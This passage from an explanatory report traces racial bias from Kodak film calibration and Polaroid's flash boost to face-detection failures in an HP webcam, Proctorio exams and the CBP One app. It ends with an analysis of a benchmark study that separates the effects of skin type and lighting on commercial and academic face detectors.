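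Competition also pushed Kodak to change its film. Roth adds that Kodak wanted to break into Japan, where Fuji dominated the market, and to sell more film worldwide. *The Racial Bias Built Into Photography* (Lewis, 2019) reports that professionals who photographed darker skin came to prefer Fuji because its slide film handled brown skin better than Kodak's. These photographers could switch brands without having to convince Kodak that their complaint was serious.

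### Vericolor III and a wider range

Roth names two films that came out of Kodak's Rochester laboratory under its manager, Richard Wien. One was Vericolor III, an early-1980s portrait film for wedding photographers, who had to show a white gown and a black tuxedo in the same picture.

A white gown reflects about 90% of the light. If a tuxedo reflects 3%, it is about five stops darker than the gown and nearly two stops darker than the cheek of a guest with average dark skin, which reflects 11%. A film that keeps detail in both garments will also record the guest's face, even if its designers never thought about skin.

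Kodak (1996) advertises a "long straight-line portion" in its data sheet for Vericolor III, meaning that the steep middle of the film's characteristic curve covers a wide range of exposures. Kodak's black-and-white sample film gives an idea of how this could help with a dark face. In the dim school picture, the dark-skinned child's two cheeks differed in density by only 0.02. If the toe of that film's curve began two stops further into the shadows, the same cheeks in the same light would differ by 0.17, a difference that required four times as much light on the original film.

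A faster film, which needs less light, improves shadow detail in the same way. But if it doesn't record a wider range of brightness, bright objects lose detail sooner, because the shoulder of the curve moves along with the toe. A film with a wider range can record detail in darker shadows without moving the shoulder.

Kodak was also making its film more sensitive to light, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with skin. According to the journal of SMPTE, the society of film and television engineers, the company won an Emmy in 1983 for a cinema film that gave better pictures in low light. The film it replaced had won an Emmy the year before. This work would have improved pictures of dark faces even if no parent or chocolate maker had complained.

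Paper limits the benefit of film with a wider range, because a print holds a narrower range of tones than a negative. A contributor to the Photrio thread describes a group picture of violin students at his daughter's music school. When the exposure was set for the fairest student, only the teeth of the darkest were visible. When it was set for the darkest, the fairest student's face showed only two dots for eyes. He blames the film, but another member replies that a properly exposed negative had probably recorded everyone and that the paper could not hold it all. If so, a better film would not have improved the ordinary machine print, and someone would still have had to lighten and darken parts of it by hand.

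Later films tolerated larger exposure errors. Kodak claimed that photographers could underexpose a later version of its Portra films by two stops or overexpose it by three, according to CDRinfo's *Kodak Introduces Enhanced PORTRA Color Negative Films*. A group picture exposed for an average light face underexposes an average dark face by about 1.4 stops, which is within that tolerance unless the photographer has already used it to shoot in a dim room.

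### Gold Max and the dark horse

The other film Roth names is Gold Max, which was for amateurs. Accounts of its date differ by about twenty years. Cho puts it in the late 1970s. Lewis remembers her father buying it in Manhattan in the 1980s. Roth says Kodak launched it in the 1990s and quotes Wien describing it in 1997.

The 1990s date is the most likely. Kodak was still advertising a film called Kodacolor VR-G in October 1987, and Talbert's chronology, in *Kodak Colour Negative Film and Colour Print Making Materials & Processes*, dates Kodacolor VR 100 to 1982 and Royal Gold to 1994. Ramirez's version suggests how the dates became confused. She writes that new formulas were being developed by the late 1970s and that a film called Kodak Gold, without the "Max", was on sale in the 1980s, which may well be the one Lewis's father bought.

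Gold Max could have been a direct answer to the advertisers in the chocolate story if it dates from the late 1970s, but a 1990s release would have come some twenty years after most of their complaints, with several other Kodak films in between. Vericolor III is close enough in time to the complaints for a connection to be plausible, though that connection also rests on what executives remembered.

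Wien told Roth that Gold Max could "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects that the phrase was code for dark skin, chosen to spare Kodak embarrassment. Later accounts present her suspicion as fact and Wien's remark as a slogan. Ramirez writes that Kodak announced the film with this phrase, and Lewis writes that Kodak billed it that way, but neither cites an advertisement.

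Kodak's 1987 advertisement *The Color of Life* openly addresses Black customers. It presents Black history as "a vibrant story to be continued", with Kodak film to record it, but makes no claim about how the film renders skin. This is compatible with Roth's suspicion of a coded campaign, since a company can seek customers without mentioning an old fault. But an interview remark about a horse is weak evidence for such a campaign.

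The London artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin used the phrase as the title of an exhibition that was partly a response to Godard's refusal to use Kodak film in Mozambique. O'Toole (2013), in *Yes, but (Some Thoughts on Broomberg and Chanarin's New Work)*, dates Godard's statement that the film was racist to 1979, after his visits to the country in 1977 and 1978, which may explain the conflicting dates for the refusal. Godard made the complaint famous, but the histories of Kodak's film do not credit him with any change to it, and the work on browns had begun years before his complaint.

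For the same project, the artists took Kodak film from the late 1950s to Gabon in 2012 and salvaged one frame, a palm frond in purple and pink. Ramirez cites their tests of old film as evidence that it could not record light and dark skin together. But the film had been deteriorating for half a century, so the tests are poor evidence of how it behaved when it was fresh.

### Cards with more than one woman

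Roth dates Kodak's first multiracial reference cards to 1996 and 1997, but Lewis reproduces one dated 1995. Each card showed a Black woman, a white woman and an Asian woman. Kodak later added a Latina model.

Kodak had used such pictures internally for longer. In Brown's forum thread, a former engineer recalls choosing a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe and an African American woman for test pictures, with Asian sitters in others. This may explain why Kodak's staff and customers had different impressions of the company. Staff who saw mixed test pictures in the 1970s could honestly believe the company was dealing with the problem, while independent laboratories were still adjusting their printers to a picture of a white woman.

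A card with three complexions lets a technician notice faults that don't show on a pale face, such as a tint that appears only in dark tones. Kodak's cards were of limited use for this because, as Roth observes, all three women had rather pale skin. Laboratories were also slow to adopt them. Roth suggests that they were used to the old card and that digital photography was about to make all the cards unnecessary.

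The old Shirley remained in use in at least one place after the film era. When GBH's reporter visited a Hollywood laboratory in 2014, technicians were making custom references from photographers' own pictures, but they reset their machines to neutral with Kodak software that still contained a white Shirley from the 1980s.

### Polaroid's boost button

Polaroid added light instead of changing its film. Its ID-2 system, on sale from 1966, photographed a person with one camera and a sheet of personal details with another, then sealed the two pictures together in plastic. For a sitter with dark skin, the operator could press a button to make the flash brighter.

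In 1970 two Polaroid employees, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, learned that the company's products were reaching the South African government. Accounts differ on whether the clue was a mock-up of a passbook or a badge for the department of mines. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry a passbook with a photograph at all times, and the police used it to control where they lived and worked. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and called for a boycott of Polaroid until it ended all sales to South Africa.

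Polaroid sent two Black and two white employees to investigate. In 1971 it banned sales to the South African government but stayed in the country, on condition that its distributor improved pay for Black workers. Hunter and Williams lost their jobs. Polaroid withdrew only in 1977, after reports that the distributor was supplying the government despite the ban.

Most retellings overstate how certain the passbook connection is. Jelonnek (2019), in *Polaroid in Südafrika*, found no proof that the government used the ID-2 for passbooks on a large scale, and no surviving passbook that matches the camera's format. A group of Polaroid employees wrote in 1971 that the company had sold 65 sets in South Africa, 52 to private firms and 13 to the military, and that none had been used to take passbook pictures. They conceded that about a tenth of passbook photographs were taken on Polaroid film with other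 cameras.

Broomberg argued that Polaroid designed the button for this purpose. *Polaroid and Apartheid* (Polaroidland, 2013) quotes him as saying that the button's 42% boost exactly matches the extra light that Black skin absorbs. The arithmetic is wrong. Average light skin in the skin archive reflects 29% of the light and so absorbs 71%. Absorbing 42% more would mean absorbing 101%, which is impossible. If he meant that dark skin reflects 42% less light, the flash would have to be 72% brighter to compensate.

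Polaroidland, whose author wrote a history of the company, replies that Polaroid set the camera for white skin because most buyers and the people they photographed were white, and added the button for people with darker skin. Polaroid's American sales make this the more plausible explanation. Jelonnek reports that by 1968, 325 colleges in the United States were using the system, and several states made driving licences with it. But neither Broomberg nor Polaroidland cites a design document.

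A brighter flash works because it puts more light on the film. The boost covers only part of the average difference between dark and light skin, and the operator has to press the button for the right people. But each sitter poses alone, so the extra light doesn't overexpose anyone else's face. The workers objected to who was using the camera, not to how it rendered skin. A clearer photograph would have made a pass more useful to the police who checked it.

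### A television camera with two settings

A boost button doesn't help when two people with very different skin tones share the frame. Television crews had this problem with Whoopi Goldberg, who is dark-skinned, and Barbara Walters, who was pale. Roth writes that for a while the crews needed a separate camera for each woman and combined the pictures electronically in the control room.

In the early 1990s a Philips team in the Netherlands, working with the Japanese company Ikegami, built a prototype camera that stored two skin-tone standards, one for darker skin and one for lighter. This avoided the compromise that a printing machine has to make when a photograph shows people with different skin tones.

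Each part of the picture still has to be matched to the right standard. A studio crew can do this because they know where each guest is sitting. A fully automatic camera would have to find the faces first, and any face it missed would get no correction. The settings also work on light that the camera has already collected, so they suit a bright studio better than a dark room.

### Whose complaint, and which remedy

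The obvious reason the advertisers succeeded where the parents had failed is that they bought film in bulk. It probably also helped that they could show Kodak the fault in its own pictures. A chocolate maker could send three kinds of chocolate to Rochester and ask for a picture in which they looked different, while a parent had only a bad print, which might be the fault of the photographer or the laboratory rather than the film. Kodak could less easily blame others when the parents lived in Rochester, because it had the contract for their children's graduation pictures.

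Kage and Lyon photographed new test subjects while chemists could still alter the emulsion, so their tests could change the film itself. Laboratories used a multiracial card when printing film that customers had already exposed, so it could improve only the print. Developers of face detectors have a similar choice. Adding faces with darker skin to the training images changes what the detector responds to, while adding them only to the final test may reveal a fault that developers still have to repair.

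Photographers could add light without waiting for Kodak to change its film, and this was often enough for a single sitter. In a group with both dark and pale skin, extra light helps the darkest face until the palest one reaches the shoulder of the film's response curve, where highlights lose detail. Beyond that point, only film with a wider exposure range helps. A face detector searching a crowd depends on the camera's range in the same way, because one exposure usually has to serve every face.

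## Reported failures: a 2009 webcam, exam software and a border app

In December 2009 two electronics store employees, Wanda and Desi, tried out the webcam on a Hewlett-Packard MediaSmart computer. Its software was meant to find a face and move the picture to keep it in view. It followed Wanda, who is white, but not Desi, who is Black. According to *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (Ferguson, 2009), their video of just over two minutes went up on YouTube on 10 December, and HP replied within two weeks.

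### A webcam that followed one face

As Silicon UK describes the video, the picture stays still while Desi is in front of the camera, moves when Wanda steps in, stops when Desi returns and starts again for Wanda. In *'Our Laptops Aren't Racist,' HP Says*, slfisher notes that the room, angle and lighting were the same for both. These matched conditions make the video better evidence than most complaints, and the second round makes it unlikely that the program had frozen. But the video shows only one person of each skin tone, so the effect of skin tone can't be separated from that of other differences between their faces.

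HP's social media strategist, Tony Welch, replied that the software used standard algorithms that compare the eyes with the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have trouble detecting the contrast in "insufficient foreground lighting" (The Register, 2009). He also directed customers to advice on lighting. According to Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*, HP added that it was working with partners to learn more, so another company may have supplied the software.

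Poor lighting cannot be the whole explanation, because Wanda sat in the same light. HP's account works only if Desi's face also reflected less light to the camera, which is the explanation for film's poor rendering of dark faces. The room would then have been bright enough for the lighter face but too dim for the darker one, and under the third prediction the gap should be widest in such light. The video shows only one light level, so it can't confirm that the gap would have closed in a brighter room.

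### How a contrast detector works

HP's description closely resembles a face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 and that was in wide use by 2009. HP's reply named no detector, so the resemblance does not prove that the webcam used this one. But the method shows how a program that compares patches of brightness can lose a dark face. It works in four steps:

1. The program moves a square window across the picture, at many positions and sizes.
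2. Inside each window it adds up the pixel values in neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one total from the other. One early comparison sets a band across the eyes against a band across the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. Another sets the eyes against the bridge of the nose.
3. It checks each difference against a threshold that training has fitted to thousands of example pictures, some with faces and some without.
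4. The comparisons form a chain of stages. The program discards a window that fails any stage and reports a face only where a window passes them all.

The chain made the detector fast because it rejects most windows, which contain no face, after a few calculations. But it can also reject a face at the start if there is too little contrast between the eyes and cheeks, however clear the other features are.

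Suppose the eyes have an average pixel value of 60 and the cheeks 160, a difference of 100, on a scale proportional to light. In a quarter of the light, the values fall to 15 and 40, a difference of 25. A detector with a fixed threshold of 50 for this difference would find the face in the brighter picture and miss it in the darker one.

Viola and Jones guarded against this by dividing each window's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. If half the window is eyes and half is cheeks, the standard deviation is 50 in full light and 12.5 in a quarter of that light. After the division, the difference between eyes and cheeks is 2 at both light levels.

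Normalisation stops working when noise is large relative to the signal. In the next table, every pixel has added random noise with a standard deviation of 5.

| Light on the face | Eyes | Cheeks | Difference | Standard deviation with noise | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60 | 160 | 100 | 50.2 | 2.0 |
| One quarter | 15 | 40 | 25 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| One sixteenth | 3.8 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
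| One sixty-fourth | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

Summing many pixels averages out most of the noise in the difference, but the noise still inflates the standard deviation, so the program divides a small difference by a number that is too large. In the same room, a face two stops darker is one row further down the table. A detector that requires a normalised difference of 1.5 finds both faces in full light but only the lighter one in a quarter of the light, much as in the HP video.

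A bright background can cause the same failure without any noise. Suppose a sunlit wall with a value of 200 fills a fifth of the window, and eyes and cheeks share the rest equally. For a lighter face, with eyes at 60 and cheeks at 160, the normalised difference between them is 1.7. A face that reflects 2.7 times less light, the average gap in the skin archive, has values of about 22 and 59, and the difference falls to 0.6. The wall now accounts for most of the spread in the window, so the program scales the face mainly by the wall's brightness. A photographic printer had the same limitation when it gave a whole class picture one exposure.

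HP's phrase about foreground lighting would fit this case well. The remedy would be to light the face with a lamp, because a longer exposure also brightens the wall and leaves the normalised difference unchanged until the wall reaches the maximum pixel value.

### Robin Pocornie's exams

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. To reach the questions, students had to pass a webcam check by Proctorio, a program meant to prevent cheating. She says it often failed to find her face and gave messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times it shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. She took her exams with a lamp shining in her face.

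The check she complained about was face detection, though some press reports call it facial recognition. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that the program ran a face detection algorithm on the webcam picture to determine whether anyone was present.

The message about the dark room may have been correct. But if the program estimates the room's light from the brightness of the whole picture, a dark-skinned face that fills much of the frame will lower the estimate, and the program may report a dark room when the room is well lit.

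Pocornie took her case to the Institute, which assesses discrimination complaints, and argued that the software disadvantaged her because of her skin colour. In law, a rule or tool that treats everyone alike can still be indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantages a protected group and its user has no objective justification.

In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found that Pocornie had presented enough facts for a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had done so in a case about an algorithm. She and the university agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her, and academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on darker skin. She had no effective way to examine the program herself, and the Institute noted that the Court of Justice of the European Union allows people in that position to rely on more general data.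 *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes the result as prima facie evidence of indirect discrimination, which is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it.

The university said its logs showed no unusual trouble for Pocornie, but it did not adequately compare her with other students or provide their average login time, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). Proctorio had commissioned an outside study that reportedly found no discrimination, but the company had not published it, so nobody could check it. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

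The final ruling, in October 2023, instead found that the university's use of the software was not discriminatory. According to the ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), the university had shown that Pocornie "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students". The Institute attributed her slow verification in one exam and her restart to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Neither ruling was binding.

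Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had relied on information from Proctorio under the pressure of the pandemic. The Institute did criticise the university for taking seven months to deal with the complaint. Ad Valvas reports that the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. In its own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam admits only that it did not handle the complaint with sufficient care.

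Pocornie's lamp weakens the comparison with other students. If it worked, her logs include only the failures that remained after she had corrected the lighting, while her classmates' logs show how the software performed without extra light. Equal numbers of problems would then hide her greater need for light. Pocornie made the same point after the ruling, saying that her white fellow students did not have to take their exams with a light in their faces.

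Her glasses complicate the case further, because they have nothing to do with the brightness of her skin. A lamp can cause glare on glasses, so the lamp used to fix one failure may have contributed to another.

### CBP One at the Mexican border

In January 2023 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began requiring asylum seekers at the Mexican border to book appointments through a mobile app, CBP One. Within weeks activists reported that it often failed to recognise the faces of Black and darker-skinned migrants, according to the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications*. Anyone the app rejected could lose access to the asylum process.

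Most of the reports come from aid groups. The Border Chronicle's *Facing Bias* describes the problem in Reynosa, where the Sidewalk School and a church group ran a shelter for Black asylum seekers, and in Tijuana, where many Haitians were waiting. The Guardian's *Facial recognition bias frustrates Black asylum applicants to US, advocates say* (2023) also cites nonprofits whose clients with darker skin could not register.

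According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, applicants used the app's camera to submit a selfie, which the government compared with stored pictures, and to take a liveness test, which checks that a real person and not a photograph is in front of the camera. Defense Daily's *Facial Comparison Technology Scoring High Regardless Of Country Of Origin* reports that Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told a congressional hearing that the problem was in the liveness test, that changes to CBP's procedures had fixed it, and that face matching was highly accurate whatever country people came from. Representative Maxwell Frost replied that his office was still hearing from organisations about people with darker skin whom the app delayed, according to Defense Daily.

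Sabatino's answer does not contradict the aid groups. A liveness test has to find a face before it can check whether the face is live, so a missed face would appear as a liveness error. High matching accuracy does not rule out missed faces, because the match rate includes only people whose picture reached the matching stage.

Her statement that new procedures solved the problem gives little information about the cause. Better instructions about light would help if the faces were underexposed. But an agency can also reduce errors by asking fewer people to take the test, without changing the detector.

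The app had many other faults. Markey (2023), a senator's letter to the Department of Homeland Security, cites reports that it could not handle the number of applicants, and one user described an endless loop back to the first step. In Marketplace's *U.S. border protection app causes tech headaches for asylum seekers*, a man at a shelter in Tijuana complains of crashes, frozen screens and weak Wi-Fi. Such faults could also produce a difference by skin tone, because Black migrants in Reynosa had their own shelter. If its connection was worse than elsewhere, its residents would have had more failures even with a perfect face detector. The aid groups specifically mentioned faces that the app did not detect, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a user may not be able to tell a missed face from a failed upload.

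### From complaints to rates and causes

None of these cases gives a failure rate, which would require knowing, for each skin tone, how many people used the software and how many had trouble. The number of complaints also depends on whether people expect to be believed and whether they know an organisation that will pass the complaint on. Publicity can raise the number without any change in the software, and fear of the authorities can lower it.

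Even a full record of one person's failures is weak evidence of how often a detector fails for people with similar skin. If a detector failed in 5% of exams for lighter-skinned students and 10% for darker-skinned ones, and each student took six exams, about 26% of the lighter-skinned students would have at least one failure and 53% of the darker-skinned ones would have none. A darker-skinned student could therefore easily have no more trouble than her lighter-skinned classmates, even though the software was twice as likely to fail on her in each exam.

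Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the same Dutch Institute, makes the reverse point that accuracy measured across a group does not show how a system performed in an individual case. This helps explain how both rulings could be reasonable. Research on groups was enough to make the university answer the complaint, but could not establish what had happened in Pocornie's exams. Naomi Appelman, chair of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, concluded that the case shows how hard it is to prove in law that an algorithm discriminates. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom drew the same lesson in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

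The reports are more informative about causes, mainly because they describe what people did to get past the software. Pocornie was not the only student to use a lamp. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) cites press reports of Black and Afro-Latina students in online exams who shone bright lights on their faces until the software detected them. Photographers used the same remedy for film, and Polaroid built it into a camera. If the extra light worked for the students, too little light on the face was at least part of the problem, which would fit the fourth prediction.

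But a lamp can also help when the problem is in the training images. A detector trained on few dark faces may need a clearer picture of a dark face than of a light one, and a lamp provides it. The fact that a lamp helped therefore doesn't show whether the camera or the training caused the failure. The reports also don't mention how often students tried a lamp and still weren't detected.

Commenting on Times Higher Education's article about the final ruling, a reader asked whether other dark-skinned students had the same trouble and whether Pocornie kept her room dim. The university could have investigated both questions in an afternoon by testing a few dozen students of different skin tones on one laptop, with a lamp on and then off. That test would have been too small to measure a modest difference in failure rates, but it could have revealed a large one and shown whether more light removed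 it.

### How the film history entered the debate

Roth connects Shirley cards with the HP webcam in her essay for Revista ZUM. She writes that tests by various consumers showed that the camera "could only detect light skinned faces". The video can't support such a broad claim, since it shows one Black man in one room. She blames the designers' narrow testing, while HP blamed light and contrast, which is closer to the physical account of film.

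Another of Roth's examples is Nikon's Coolpix S630 camera, which she says asked Asian users "Did someone blink" every time they used its face detection in 2010. Roth describes this as a failure to recognise them, but a camera normally has to find a face and its eyes before it can warn about a blink, so the software had apparently mistaken open eyes for closed ones.

The calibration of film does not predict the Nikon camera's error. Many East Asian people have skin as light as that of the women on the Shirley cards, and more light would not change the shape of their eyes. A test group with too few Asian faces would explain the false warnings, so Roth's broader account fits both the camera and the webcam, while the physical account fits only the webcam. The Nikon case is an early sign that the fifth prediction, that only brightness matters, will not hold for software that has to interpret a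 face.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought Roth's work into the technical literature. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. People often cite the paper in arguments about missed faces, although classifying a face is a different task from detecting one.

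Buolamwini and Gebru cite Roth's 2009 article on film history for the point that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. They raise this as a possible objection to their own results, because badly exposed pictures could have caused the errors. To answer it, they separately analysed their portraits of South African members of parliament, which had the most consistent lighting and included many lighter and darker faces. The differences in accuracy remained, and they concluded that picture quality did not appear to explain them. Weerts cites Buolamwini and Gebru's paper for another explanation, that a system trained mainly on pictures of light-skinned people may work less well on others.

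Lewis connects the two histories more closely. Her essay begins with a lighting technician who told her before a lecture that her jacket was lighter than her face and that this would be a problem. It then turns to Shirley cards and Buolamwini's work, and she calls algorithmic bias "the end stage of a longstanding problem". The technician faced a real exposure problem, the same one as in the class photographs. But Lewis does not test whether it also causes software errors, which may come from training on too few dark faces, however well lit.

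*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* cites Lewis's essay in discussing why detectors might do worse on dark-skinned and dimly lit people. It suggests that the reasons may include luminance and pixel intensity, which have worked against darker-skinned people in photography for decades. The researchers say that they can only speculate, since they had no access to the commercial systems, and that their study does not examine cause and effect. The claim had by then passed from the memories of Kodak's staff to Roth's interviews, Lewis's essay and a technical paper, but nobody along the way had measured whether the cause that spoiled the photographs also makes detectors miss faces.

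## The Casual Conversations benchmark: skin type and dim light together

None of the complaints about webcams, exam software or the border app included a failure rate. In May 2021 Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, three computer scientists at the University of Maryland, measured error rates for the face detectors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell (*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, 2021). They used four collections of pictures. One of them, Facebook's Casual Conversations, is labelled for both skin type and room lighting, so its results bear directly on whether the gap in error rates between darker and lighter skin widens in dimmer light.

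### Seventy-five damaged copies of each picture

The researchers started with 66,662 pictures.

| Collection | Pictures | Contents | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 14,919 | Cropped faces from everyday photographs | Age, gender |
| Casual Conversations | 21,444 | One frame from each video of an actor | Age, gender, skin type, light |
| MIAP | 8,194 | Ordinary scenes, sometimes with several people | Age, gender |
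| UTKFace | 22,105 | One main person in each picture | Age, gender, ethnicity |

The actors in Casual Conversations gave their own age and gender. Raters placed each actor on the Fitzpatrick scale and judged the light in each video. To stop large groups from dominating, the researchers took at most 1,500 pictures from any one combination of labels, such as darker-skinned women aged 19 to 45 in bright rooms.

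A program then made 75 damaged copies of every picture by applying 15 kinds of damage, known as corruptions, at five levels of severity. Three corruptions add noise, including one that imitates the random arrival of photons. Four blur the picture, and three cover it with artificial snow, frost or fog. The other five change its brightness or contrast, warp it, break it into coarse blocks or compress it heavily. Including the originals, there were 5,066,312 pictures, and the researchers sent them to all three detectors at a total cost of about $17,500.

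Scoring a detector requires knowing how many faces each picture contains, but none of the collections had boxes drawn around the faces. The researchers therefore treated the detector's result on the undamaged picture as the correct answer. If it found one face in the original, finding one in the damaged copy counted as a success, and any other number counted as an error, whether the detector had missed the face or reported an extra one.

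The researchers tested this shortcut by drawing boxes by hand in 772 random pictures. Errors in the face count correlated closely (0.91) with the scores based on the boxes. Still, the error rates measure how often damage to a picture changes a result the detector had already produced, not how often the detector misses a face in an ordinary photograph.

### Errors by skin type and by light

In the Casual Conversations pictures, the error rate was 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. It was 12.5% in dim rooms and 7.8% in bright ones. Both differences are in the direction of the first two predictions, that detectors do worse on darker faces and worse on everyone in dim light. But light mattered far more than skin type, since the error rate was 60% higher in dim rooms than in bright ones and only about 14% higher for darker skin than for lighter skin.

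Dooley and colleagues mostly report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the failures divided by the successes, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. An error rate of 9.7% for darker skin gives odds of 0.107, and 8.5% for lighter skin gives 0.093, so the odds ratio is 1.16.

The next table gives odds ratios for each company's detector on the Casual Conversations pictures. They come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of several factors at once, so each ratio measures the effect of one factor with the others held constant. The paper reports the effect of one extra year of age, and the last column shows that effect compounded over 30 years.

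| Detector | Darker vs lighter skin | Dim vs bright light | Men vs women | 30 years older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.17 | 2.21 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Microsoft | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Google | 1.09 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

Amazon's detector made the fewest errors on these pictures but had the largest relative gap between skin types, so a buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have chosen it.

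The noise corruptions, along with some of the weather ones, caused many more errors in dim rooms than in bright ones, while many other corruptions did not. This fits the physical account of noise well, because the same amount of noise hides more of the contrast in a dim picture. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, was the hardest corruption on this collection, and it has nothing to do with light. Because an average over all 15 corruptions includes ones like this, it is an imprecise test of a theory about underexposure.

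### More of the darker-skinned actors sat in dim rooms

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, the expanded version of the study, 4,291 of the 11,770 pictures of darker-skinned people (36%) came from dim rooms, compared with 2,033 of the 9,674 pictures of lighter-skinned people (21%). This difference explains part of the gap between skin types. Since detectors do worse in dim rooms, the darker-skinned group would have had more errors even if skin type made no difference.

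The following estimate of that effect is this report's own calculation and appears in neither paper. It gives every picture the average error rate for its light, whatever the person's skin type:

darker skin: 0.36 × 12.5% + 0.64 × 7.8% = 9.5%

lighter skin: 0.21 × 12.5% + 0.79 × 7.8% = 8.8%

The difference in lighting alone would therefore produce a gap of about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 60% of the 1.2-point gap in the reported rates. The share is nearly the same if the calculation uses separate error rates for each skin type, taken from one of the paper's regressions.

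The researchers' main regression gives a similar result. Holding light, age, gender, corruption and detector constant lowers the odds ratio for darker skin from the 1.16 implied by the raw error rates to 1.10, so a smaller gap remains.

The imbalance in lighting also varies with age, and the largest gap between skin types appears in the age group with the largest imbalance.

| Age | Share of darker-skin pictures in dim light | Share of lighter-skin pictures in dim light | Odds ratio, darker vs lighter skin |
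|---|---|---|---|
| 19–45 | 48% | 26% | 1.30 |
| 45–64 | 25% | 17% | 1.07 |
| 65 and over | 14% | 16% | 1.05 |

The odds ratios in this table come from a regression that does not adjust for lighting. Dooley and colleagues single out men aged 19 to 45, for whom the detectors made 27 errors on darker skin for every 20 on lighter skin. In that group, half the pictures of darker-skinned men came from dim rooms, compared with 24% of those of lighter-skinned men. By the same method as before, the difference in lighting alone would produce about 23 errors for every 20, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained.

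These shares describe the researchers' sample, not the whole Casual Conversations collection. The limit of 1,500 pictures reduced the largest groups, including darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women aged 19 to 45 in dim rooms.

The adjustment also assumes that a person's skin tone didn't affect how raters judged the lighting. A rater could mistake a dark face for a dim room, as Proctorio's webcam check may have done. Some of the apparent effect of lighting would then be due to skin tone. This possibility matters more for the next result.

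### The gap narrows in dim light

Dooley and colleagues found that the odds ratio between darker and lighter skin fell from 1.09 in bright rooms to 1.03 in dim ones. This contradicts the third prediction, that the gap between skin types should widen as the light falls, until detectors fail on both groups.

The ratio between two error rates can shrink while the gap between them grows, so the rates themselves are worth checking. The following rates, derived from the regression behind this comparison, are about a tenth higher than those in the paper's text.

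| Light | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Dim | 14.0% | 14.3% | 0.3 | 1.03 |

The gap narrows on this scale too. Both groups have many more errors in dim light, but the lighter-skinned group loses slightly more ground.

The prediction does allow the gap to close again in near darkness, once a detector misses everyone. That is unlikely to be the reason here, because the detectors still gave the right count for about six out of seven damaged pictures from dim rooms.

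Other gaps also narrowed in dim light, which is a better clue. The odds ratio between people aged 45 to 64 and those aged 19 to 45 fell from 1.15 in bright rooms to 1.08 in dim ones, and the ratio between men and women fell from 1.13 to 1.06. Skin reflectance doesn't obviously explain why a detector would treat older and younger people more alike in dim light.

Dim light may simply add errors for everyone. If it ruined about 6% of the otherwise successful pictures for every skin type, the odds ratio between skin types would fall from 1.08 to 1.05 with no change in how the detector handles dark skin. That would explain more than half of the drop in the ratio, but not the drop in the percentage-point gap, which would stay at about 0.6.

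### Six detectors and a different score

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* repeated the test with the three commercial detectors and three academic ones, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The academic detectors had all scored near the top on WIDER FACE, a standard test for face detectors. The study also replaced the count of faces with average precision, which reflects where a detector places its boxes as well as whether it finds a face.

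To calculate it, the researchers compared each box in a damaged picture with the box the same detector had drawn in the original. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. They then counted matches at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averaged the results. A detector can therefore lose points for drawing a slightly shifted box around a face it found.

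All six detectors did significantly worse on darker skin, and all except YOLO5Face did worse in dim rooms. The paper states that the difference in precision between skin types "decreases to zero in dimly lit environments." Its appendix supports this only for Amazon, Microsoft and MogFace, where tests found no significant difference between skin types in dim rooms. The tests did find a significant difference for Google, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. The appendix gives only the probability that chance would produce such a difference, so it does not show which skin type did better or whether the gap was wider than in bright rooms.

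The academic detectors matter because their code and training methods are public and include no measures to treat groups equally. In an earlier comparison, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) concluded that commercial detectors were always at least as biased as an academic one. The combined paper finds no systematic difference, though the widest gaps by skin type and by light occurred in commercial detectors. Either way, the gaps are not limited to one company's product.

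### How little it would take to reverse the result
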